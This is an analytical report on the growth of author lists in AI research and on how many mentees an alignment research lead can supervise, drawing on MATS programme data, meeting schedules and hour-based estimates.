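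Looser rules about credit could lengthen author lists without any change in the work. An engineer who would once have been thanked in the acknowledgements may now be an author, which is fairer to the engineer but makes the project look larger. The analysis of NeurIPS attributes the growth in author counts to both collaboration between institutions and broader ideas of who counts as a contributor, but doesn't measure how much each adds.

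Pressure to publish gives researchers a reason to share authorship. Suppose three people each write one paper. If each adds the other two as authors, everyone has three papers to show a hiring committee, although the group still wrote only three in total. The author lists don't show how much they helped one another.

*Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that this pressure has increased. Papers per AI faculty member doubled within a decade to more than 4.5 a year, over twice the rate in other areas of computer science. However, this figure is the number of papers divided by the number of professors, without counting their students and postdocs. It could have doubled because the average professor's group doubled in size, without anyone working faster or feeling more pressure.

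### Output per author and the most prolific authors

Researchers seem more productive if every co-author gets full credit for a paper. Li and colleagues compared this method with fractional counting, which divides each paper equally among its authors. The two are linked by

Q = W/n

where W is the average number of papers a person appears on in a year, n is the average number of authors per paper, and Q is the average number of papers per person after dividing the credit.

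| Computer science preprints | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a person appears on, W | 1.54 | 2.36 | +53% |
| Authors per paper, n | 2.64 | 4.75 | +80% |
| Papers per person after dividing the credit, Q | 0.58 | 0.50 | −15% |

The result reverses when credit is divided among coauthors because author lists grew faster than the number of papers each person appeared on. The same happened at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, where papers per author rose 37% under full credit but fell 4.5% under divided credit. Almost all the growth in the number of papers came from having more authors.

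Among established researchers who posted computer science preprints in both 2021 and 2025, divided output rose from 0.70 to 0.99 papers a year. Newcomers averaged only 0.33 in 2025, and there were three times as many of them, so they pulled the overall average down. But people who publish in both years are a selected group, and some had probably become leads in the meantime, so their output may have risen because they had more students.

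Giving every coauthor full credit for a paper has its largest effect on the counts of the most prolific authors. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) examines 87,137 papers from 11 AI conferences between 2014 and 2023, and defines a prolific author as someone with at least five papers at one conference in the same year. NeurIPS had more than 250 such authors in 2023. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, 1% of that year's authors appeared on more than half the papers. One person had over 80 papers across the 11 conferences in 2023.

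The prolific 1% of authors at CVPR did not necessarily do half the work. If each of their papers had one prolific author among five, dividing credit equally would give them a tenth of the credit for the whole conference. Preprint data suggest a similar figure. Li and colleagues' numbers imply that the 0.8% of authors who had more than four papers each after credit was divided produced about 11% of computer science preprints in 2025.

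Equal shares are only a rough guide to who did the work, but someone who publishes 80 papers a year has little time for each. A person who spends 20 hours a week on research, about what the average American professor expects to spend, would have 12.5 hours per paper. That is enough to discuss the plan and read a few drafts, but not to supervise an inexperienced student through the whole project. Other people must be providing most of the daily guidance, or the author must be contributing very little to some of the papers.

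Conferences can discourage individual authors from accumulating very high paper counts. IJCAI allows each author to submit at most eight papers a year, and prolific authors have recently appeared on fewer than 3% of its papers. Azad and Banu attribute this to the limit, although some authors may have sent their other papers elsewhere.

### Whether larger teams do better

Larger teams have a small advantage in peer review. In the personal analysis of the three conferences, rejected ICLR papers had a mean of 4.46 authors, papers accepted as posters had 5.01, and those chosen for talks had 5.46. An extra author may catch mistakes or run another experiment. But the comparison doesn't account for the year or the authors' institutions, and well-funded laboratories may have both more people and better papers. The NeurIPS data aren't a useful check, because they include only 1,213 rejected papers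 and more than 30,000 accepted ones.

Companies and universities also contribute different things. By the same analysis, the two most cited papers from ICLR 2025 were *KAN* and *SAM 2*. *KAN*, by eight university researchers, proposed a new design for neural networks that others could try on modest equipment. *SAM 2*, by 18 people at Meta, presented a trained system that picks out objects in images and video, along with the data needed to build it. Citations don't show which was the better use of people, since many researchers cite a system simply because they used it.

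Small teams can also do influential work inside companies. The most cited NeurIPS paper of 2021 in the analysis, which showed that diffusion models could produce better images than the leading alternative, had two authors, both at OpenAI. The most cited paper of 2020 was OpenAI's on the language model GPT-3, which had 31 authors, and the second was on diffusion models, by three people at the University of California, Berkeley. Because these papers are famous successes, they don't show how often teams of each size produce influential work.

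By Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures, 64% of AI preprints in 2025 still had only university authors, and 9% had only company authors. This comparison is unfair to companies, which have fewer reasons to publish and may keep their most valuable results secret.

Computing power makes it especially hard to tell whether team size matters. It can improve the results, by allowing a larger model or more experiments, and it can also make the team larger, because larger experiments need more people to run them. Suppose that papers using 1,000 chips receive 200 citations each and papers using ten chips receive 20, whatever the size of the team. If the larger experiments need 15 people and the smaller ones need three, the larger teams will have ten times as many citations per paper. Yet adding 12 people to one of the smaller teams would not increase its citations unless it also got more chips.

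University groups could get around a shortage of chips by working with companies, but Maganur and Kejriwal found that joint papers were only about a quarter to a third as common as they would be if authors chose one another at random. They suggest that unequal access to computing power may limit such collaboration, but they did not test this. Random choice is an unrealistic standard, since most people work mainly with colleagues at their own institution.

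A fairer test would compare teams of different sizes that have the same amount of computing power. A company could give several teams equal access to its machines and assign three people to some and ten to others. Universities could do something similar when they allocate time on a shared cluster. Both would need to judge the work by more than citations. They would also need to record who directed whom, because a team of ten with three leads may work much like three small teams.

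## How many mentees an alignment research lead can direct

A researcher who mentors alongside a job at an AI company can probably direct two or three people, and a full-time alignment lead about seven. With help from a research manager, the full-time lead might direct nine. These are rough estimates based on assumed working hours, because no public study seems to compare the results of alignment leads with different numbers of mentees.

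### What an alignment research lead does

Some alignment leads run a team inside an AI company, and others head a small nonprofit or a university group. Many also mentor newcomers through a fellowship programme. The mentee usually writes the code and runs the experiments, and the lead helps decide which ones to run.

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. He described his role as a mentor in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* (2025), an advertisement for mentees. He helps people choose a problem, abandon a dead end, design an experiment that could rule out other explanations, and find earlier work they have missed. He argues that these skills, which he calls research taste, take very little time to use but a long time to learn, because feedback is poor.

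If he is right, an hour of a good lead's time can improve a week of a mentee's work, and a lead can direct more people than the difficulty of the research would suggest. But this only works if the mentee arrives with results good enough to judge. A mentee who cannot get the code to run needs slower help, and Nanda warns applicants that he expects them to work independently.

### How the mentoring programmes work

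MATS, an independent nonprofit, runs the best-documented programme. *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors planned. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and each joins a "stream" led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. They usually submit a research plan midway and present their results at the end. About 2,200 people applied for that cohort, according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of how the programme selects fellows.

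Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of those who applied in recent cohorts were accepted. These extensions add to a mentor's load but aren't included in a count of new fellows. MATS has also moved to three cohorts a year. A mentor who took three fellows from every cohort and kept one of them for a further year would soon have six at a time.

Anthropic runs a similar fellowship with its own researchers as mentors and about $15,000 a month of computing for each fellow. More than 35% of past fellows later joined Anthropic full time. That is a good hiring rate, but it doesn't show how many fellows one mentor can direct. SPAR, a remote programme with a part-time option and no stipend, took about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as MATS.

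### Whether mentors are scarce

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people AI safety organisations needed. It concluded that technical organisations are short of senior researchers who can supervise others. Even when an organisation has money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers, though MATS doesn't give the number. Organisations therefore prefer people who need little supervision, which shuts out promising beginners. Some larger organisations, by contrast, had room for more people but could not get internal approval for the posts.

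MATS has a stake in this finding because it trains researchers who may later become mentors. Its account of the interviews also ends with an appeal for donations. MATS chose which organisations to approach, and it describes the result as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. But the finding is also partly inconvenient for MATS, since a shortage of supervisors makes it harder for its fellows to find jobs.

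Others in the field doubt that mentors are so scarce. They argue that many moderately experienced researchers could already take mentees, much as graduate students guide undergraduates, and that plenty would gladly give half an hour a week. The number of volunteers supports this view. For the winter 2024–25 cohort, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS and asked for a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to accept 80. For summer 2025, MATS had 115 mentor applicants and ended up with 57 mentors, according to its researcher profile *Naci Cankaya*.

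Both sides could be right, because they describe different commitments. A MATS mentor gives a few hours a week for three months, and the programme handles the stipend, the office and much of the administration. An organisation that hires a junior researcher needs someone to supervise that person for years. Many researchers may therefore volunteer to mentor fellows while the organisations that employ them still lack supervisors.

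Willing mentors may also differ in quality. MATS asked 12 outside advisers to rate mentor applicants for winter 2024–25. It generally accepted those who scored at least 7 out of 10, and added some who scored between 5 and 7 to cover neglected research areas. Mentors requested almost three times as many fellows as MATS had places for, so it would have had to turn down good mentors or give them fewer fellows than they wanted. At least in this programme, places for fellows were scarcer than offers to mentor them.

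The two sides of the argument over half an hour of mentoring a week differ mainly over how many suitable people would offer it. One writer who thinks mentors are hard to find suggested a minimum of an hour every other week for most people, which is the same amount. Neither side has compared the results of mentees who got half an hour with the results of those who got more. Half an hour a week adds up to six hours over a 12-week fellowship, which might be enough to steer a project but would leave little time to check its data.

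A less senior mentor with more time may be better than a famous one who has little time. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most famous PhD supervisors are often the worst, because they are too busy or because good researchers are not always patient supervisors. But if research taste takes years to acquire, a mid-level researcher has less of it to pass on. A programme could pair a mid-level mentor who meets the fellow every week with a senior one who helps choose the problem and reviews the plan.

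One large MATS stream, the megastream, already divides the work this way. Dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations pitch projects, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences. Each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions. Co-mentors join meetings as needed, though some are as involved as the primary mentor.

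### Mentees per mentor and hours per week

MATS had 1.7 fellows per mentor in its summer 2025 cohort and planned for 1.2 in summer 2026. These ratios understate the average mentor's load because many mentors share fellows. For instance, if every fellow in the 2026 cohort had two mentors, the average mentor would work with 2.4 fellows.

The average number of fellows per mentor also differs from the number that the average fellow's mentor has. Suppose one mentor has six fellows and four others have one each. The average is two fellows per mentor, but six of the ten fellows share a mentor with five others. MATS reported that the median fellow in winter 2024–25 had a mentor with three fellows, up from two in the previous cohort.

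The 87 mentors who applied asked for an average of 2.6 fellows each, which also suggests how many they consider manageable. Most presumably had other work, so this number describes part-time mentors.

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with a mentor, plus messages. Streams organise that time in very different ways. The table shows what the meeting arrangements of four streams would look like for a mentor with four fellows.

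| Mentor or stream | Scheduled meetings | Hours a week with four fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Conmy, interpretability | One hour with the whole group, plus unscheduled meetings | 1 |
| Neel Nanda, interpretability | 1.5 hours with each pair | 3 |
| Alignment Research Center, theory | At least one hour with each fellow, and often two or three | 4 to 12 |
| An agent foundations stream, on when people can justifiably trust an AI system | One hour with each fellow and two with the group | 6 |

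These hours don't include reading and messages, which could take as long as the meetings. Mentors in several streams promise to answer questions within a day or two. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, so they can get advice from people other than their official mentor.

Neel Nanda is an example of how many people a part-time mentor can direct under favourable conditions. For early 2026 he planned to direct about eight fellows while running his team at DeepMind. They would work in four pairs, so scheduled meetings would take six hours a week, or 45 minutes per fellow. He had previously mentored nine people at the same time, according to The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*.

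Nanda's results seem good. He reports that all his recent fellows published a paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference. But he selects fellows unusually carefully. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and the best 32 or so enter a five-week online phase that ends with a two-week project in pairs. Only about eight continue. He tells applicants to the online phase that "there's one of me and 30+ of you", and that they will have to decide how to spend their time. If another mentor took eight people without this selection, several might need far more than 45 minutes.

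Pairing also halves the number of project plans the lead has to think through. Nanda's eight fellows have four projects between them. A programme that counts only mentees would treat his load as equal to that of a mentor with eight separate projects, even though eight projects are probably much harder to supervise.

In a survey of mentors in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. Adding the fellow may still be worthwhile, because the fellow may achieve more with that time than the mentor would have. But a programme that fills every place its mentors offer leaves them less time for their own research.

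### What research managers take over

Most MATS fellows and mentors meet weekly with a research manager, who tracks progress, helps fellows who are stuck and coordinates projects. *Applying to MATS* (2026) describes fellows checking in with both mentors and research managers while they revise their plans. Staff at Anthropic's fellowship do some of the same work. An Anthropic job advertisement lists managing milestones and approving each fellow's spending on computing.

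MATS said it introduced this kind of support partly because mentors often had only one or two hours a week, enough to discuss the technical side of the research. Support staff could help fellows work out what they most needed from that time. MATS also wanted to separate support from evaluation. A fellow who hopes for a job or a reference from the mentor may hide a problem from them, but might mention it to someone who has no influence over either.

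It is less clear how much of the mentor's time this saves. After the winter 2023–24 programme, the median mentor estimated that research management let them accomplish 10% more and gained them four productive hours. If those four hours cover the whole programme of about ten weeks, the saving was 24 minutes a week, or eight minutes per fellow with about three fellows per mentor. The median fellow reported gaining ten hours, so the managers may help fellows more than they free up mentors.

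A manager who works for only one or two leads could presumably take over more of their work. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) drew on 31 interviews and found that organisations approaching 20 staff needed people to manage staff, projects and research. Those managers did not need the ideas or experimental speed of a strong researcher. Several organisations had found that people with research vision were seldom willing to compromise, and preferred to hire for willingness to compromise. If these findings hold, an organisation short of research leads may be able to reduce their workload by hiring managers from outside the field.

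### What mentors' ratings show

MATS asks mentors to rate their fellows, and the average rating was between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts starting with summer 2024, according to its 2026 analysis. Between the first two of those cohorts, the median fellow went from sharing a mentor with one other fellow to sharing with two. Ratings barely changed, but this is only weak evidence that sharing a mentor with more fellows doesn't lower them, because the fellows, mentors and projects also changed.

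The ratings are also a coarse measure. Mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 69% of the variation to a single overall impression. An overloaded mentor knows each fellow less well and may give everyone a 7, so the ratings could stay steady while the mentoring got worse.

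None of the main findings in MATS's analysis concerns the number of fellows per mentor. MATS could study this because it records who mentored whom and what the fellows later published. But a simple comparison would have the same selection problem as in university labs. MATS sets each mentor's number of fellows partly by how highly its advisers rate the mentor and, for returning mentors, by ratings from research managers and earlier fellows. Better mentors therefore tend to get more fellows, so large groups could do well even if crowding hurt them.

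MATS could avoid this by asking mentors for the smallest and largest number of fellows they would accept, then allocating the places in between by lottery. The effects may be modest, so the analysis would probably have to combine several cohorts to detect them.

### An estimate from supervision hours

As in a university lab, the number of mentees a lead has time for is the hours left after other commitments divided by the hours each mentee needs, or (H − F)/h. The table applies this formula to three kinds of lead. The hours are assumptions, though the programmes' meeting schedules make some more plausible than others.

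| | Part-time mentor with a job at an AI company | Full-time lead | Full-time lead with a research manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week for mentees, H − F | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| Hours each mentee needs, h | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Mentees | 2.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Range | 1 to 4 | 5 to 10 | 6 to 15 |

The part-time mentor works 45 hours a week and spends 41 of them on their main job, which leaves four for mentoring. Each fellow gets a one-hour meeting and half an hour of reading and messages. This isn't much time, but the programme's staff help with planning, and mentors can select people who work well alone.

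The full-time lead also works 45 hours a week, spending 10 on their own research and reading and 15 on hiring, fundraising and running the organisation. For each mentee, the lead spends an hour in a meeting, an hour reading results and drafts, half an hour on messages and unplanned help, and an average of half an hour on choosing problems and career advice. This three-hour total is higher than the 2.5 hours used earlier for a university lab because alignment has fewer settled problems that a lead can hand over.

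In the third case, a research manager takes over progress checks and some planning, which saves the lead half an hour per mentee. The manager also takes on three hours of the lead's administration but meets with the lead for an hour a week, so the lead gains another two hours.

The ranges come from changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Part-time mentor | Full-time lead | Full-time lead with a research manager |
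|---|---|---|---|
| Less time for mentees (2 hours less for the part-time mentor, 5 for the others) | 1.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| More time for mentees, by the same amounts | 4.0 | 8.3 | 10.8 |
| Each mentee needs more (half an hour for the part-time mentor's, an hour for the others') | 2.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Each mentee needs less, by the same amounts | 4.0 | 10.0 | 14.7 |

The number of mentees a full-time lead can direct depends most on how much time each mentee needs. This assumption also has the least evidence, because the programmes report how much time mentors give, not how much would be enough. For a part-time mentor, the hours available for mentoring matter slightly more than the time each mentee needs. If an employer let a researcher mentor for six hours a week instead of four, the researcher could take on more than one additional fellow.

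A lead can fall outside these ranges when several favourable or several unfavourable assumptions hold at once. Nanda mentors part-time but has eight fellows, because he spends at least six hours a week on them and needs only 45 minutes of meetings for each. A full-time lead with 15 hours a week for mentees who each need four can direct fewer than four people.

The benefit of the research manager is the most doubtful part of the estimate. The assumed saving of half an hour per mentee is almost four times what MATS mentors reported. If the manager saved only eight minutes per mentee and took over no administration, the full-time lead could direct 7.0 people instead of 6.7. A manager might still be worth the salary because of the benefit to mentees, but an organisation should not hire one and immediately give the lead two more people.

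The estimate also assumes that mentees bring their own funding or that the organisation raises it as part of the lead's fixed 15 hours. If the lead must spend another hour a week fundraising for each additional mentee, the number of mentees a full-time lead can direct falls from about seven to five. The number rises if experienced members supervise newer ones, as postdocs do in university labs.

### Which findings from university labs transfer

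In any field, a lead's time is limited, and it is hard to separate the effect of a good lead from the effect of a large group. The evidence that experienced members can take over much of the daily guidance also seems likely to apply to alignment, because it concerns skills that people learn by working beside one another. Giving newcomers a leading role on a small project should suit alignment too, although a fellow with 12 weeks has little time to recover from choosing a bad question.

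Short fellowships concentrate the work of mentoring at the start. In a university lab, fourth-year students need little help, so their supervisor has time for first-years. The fellows in a new MATS cohort all start at once and need help choosing a problem in the same fortnight. A lead with spare hours in week eight may have had far too few in week one. Staggered starting dates would spread the load, as would asking mentors to prepare several possible projects before the fellows arrive, which some streams already do.

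In chemistry, physics and neuroscience, people trained in large groups were less likely to go on to lead a group of their own. Those mentees trained for years and competed for scarce academic posts, whereas alignment fellows mostly move to jobs at companies and nonprofits. Large groups could still harm fellows' careers, because the organisations MATS interviewed rely heavily on references from people they trust, and a mentor with 12 fellows may not know any of them well enough to write a convincing reference.

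The British biology survey is harder to interpret for alignment. It found that each added member contributed about as many papers as the one before, and that extra PIs raised the total considerably. But those PIs worked in established fields, where a competent scientist can find a publishable question. In alignment, researchers still disagree about which problems matter, so an inexperienced lead could have four people spend a year on something of little use. That disagreement is also a reason to have more leads, because a few senior people who share a mistaken view could otherwise misdirect most of the field.

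Alignment leads outside universities have one clear advantage over professors because they teach few or no courses. The average American professor has about 26 hours a week of commitments other than research and fundraising, while the full-time lead in the estimate has 15 hours of non-research commitments, including fundraising. The professor's figure applies to leads who work at universities.

### Signs of overload

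A lead can take on too many people without noticing, because the mentees who get the least attention may also complain the least. The signs suggested below are based on how mentoring programmes operate, and nobody has tested whether they predict poor results.

| Sign | How a lead or funder can check |
|---|---|
| Some mentees rarely see the lead | Look at the calendar for the past month, person by person |
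| Questions and drafts wait a long time | Pick ten recent messages and count the days to a reply |
| The lead has lost track of the work | Ask the lead what each mentee is testing now and which result would change the plan |
| Nobody stops weak projects | List the projects that the group has dropped or redirected in the past six months |
| The lead sees the data only in the final draft | Ask mentees when the lead last looked at their raw results |
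| The lead cannot write a specific reference | Ask for two sentences about each mentee's judgement and independence |
| Mentees take their main research problems elsewhere | Ask the research manager which problems the lead has not heard about |

A single sign may have an innocent explanation. A theorist may prefer a long meeting every fortnight, and a group whose projects are all going well has none to drop. Because the lead evaluates them, mentees will take some problems to a research manager however much time the lead has. Several signs in the same mentee are more worrying than one sign seen across the group.

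A funder should ask leads, mentees and people who have left how much supervision time mentees get. It should also look at the least supervised mentee, not only the average. A lead whose eight mentees get an average of 90 minutes a week may be giving four of them three hours each and the rest nothing.

The reference is an especially useful check because organisations already want one. The organisations MATS interviewed asked for structured evaluations of a fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence. They also said that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. If a lead can't tell which kind a mentee is, the lead probably hasn't spent enough time with them or hasn't yet let them make a decision alone.

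### AI agents and the lead's hours

AI agents can now write and run much of the code that junior researchers used to write. This could free mentees to run more experiments, but someone still has to decide whether the results are sound. According to MATS's interviews, experienced engineers got much more out of these tools than beginners. The engineers noticed and corrected an agent's bad designs, while beginners often built on them until somebody had to rewrite the code.

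When mentees cannot check an agent's work, the lead has to check it during the hours available for supervision. Suppose agents double the results that each mentee brings to a full-time lead, so that reading them takes two hours a week instead of one. Each mentee then needs four hours of the lead's time instead of three, and the lead can supervise five people instead of almost seven. The group might still produce more, because each of the five would be doing more work.

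Agents could also reduce the time a mentee needs from the lead. A fellow who can ask a model why the code fails, or which papers to read first, may save meetings with the lead for harder questions. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that language models were already good at junior-level work in many fields, though poor at expert work, and they have improved a great deal since. If they become reliable at checking experiments too, much of the extra reading could disappear.

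The organisations MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with research taste who can direct AI systems. Teaching those skills takes up most of a lead's time. A lead may therefore have fewer mentees who each run many experiments, and spend less of each meeting on code and more on which question to ask. Leads can see how their own time is shifting by recording, for a month or so, how long they spend on each mentee and how much of that time goes to checking agents' work.
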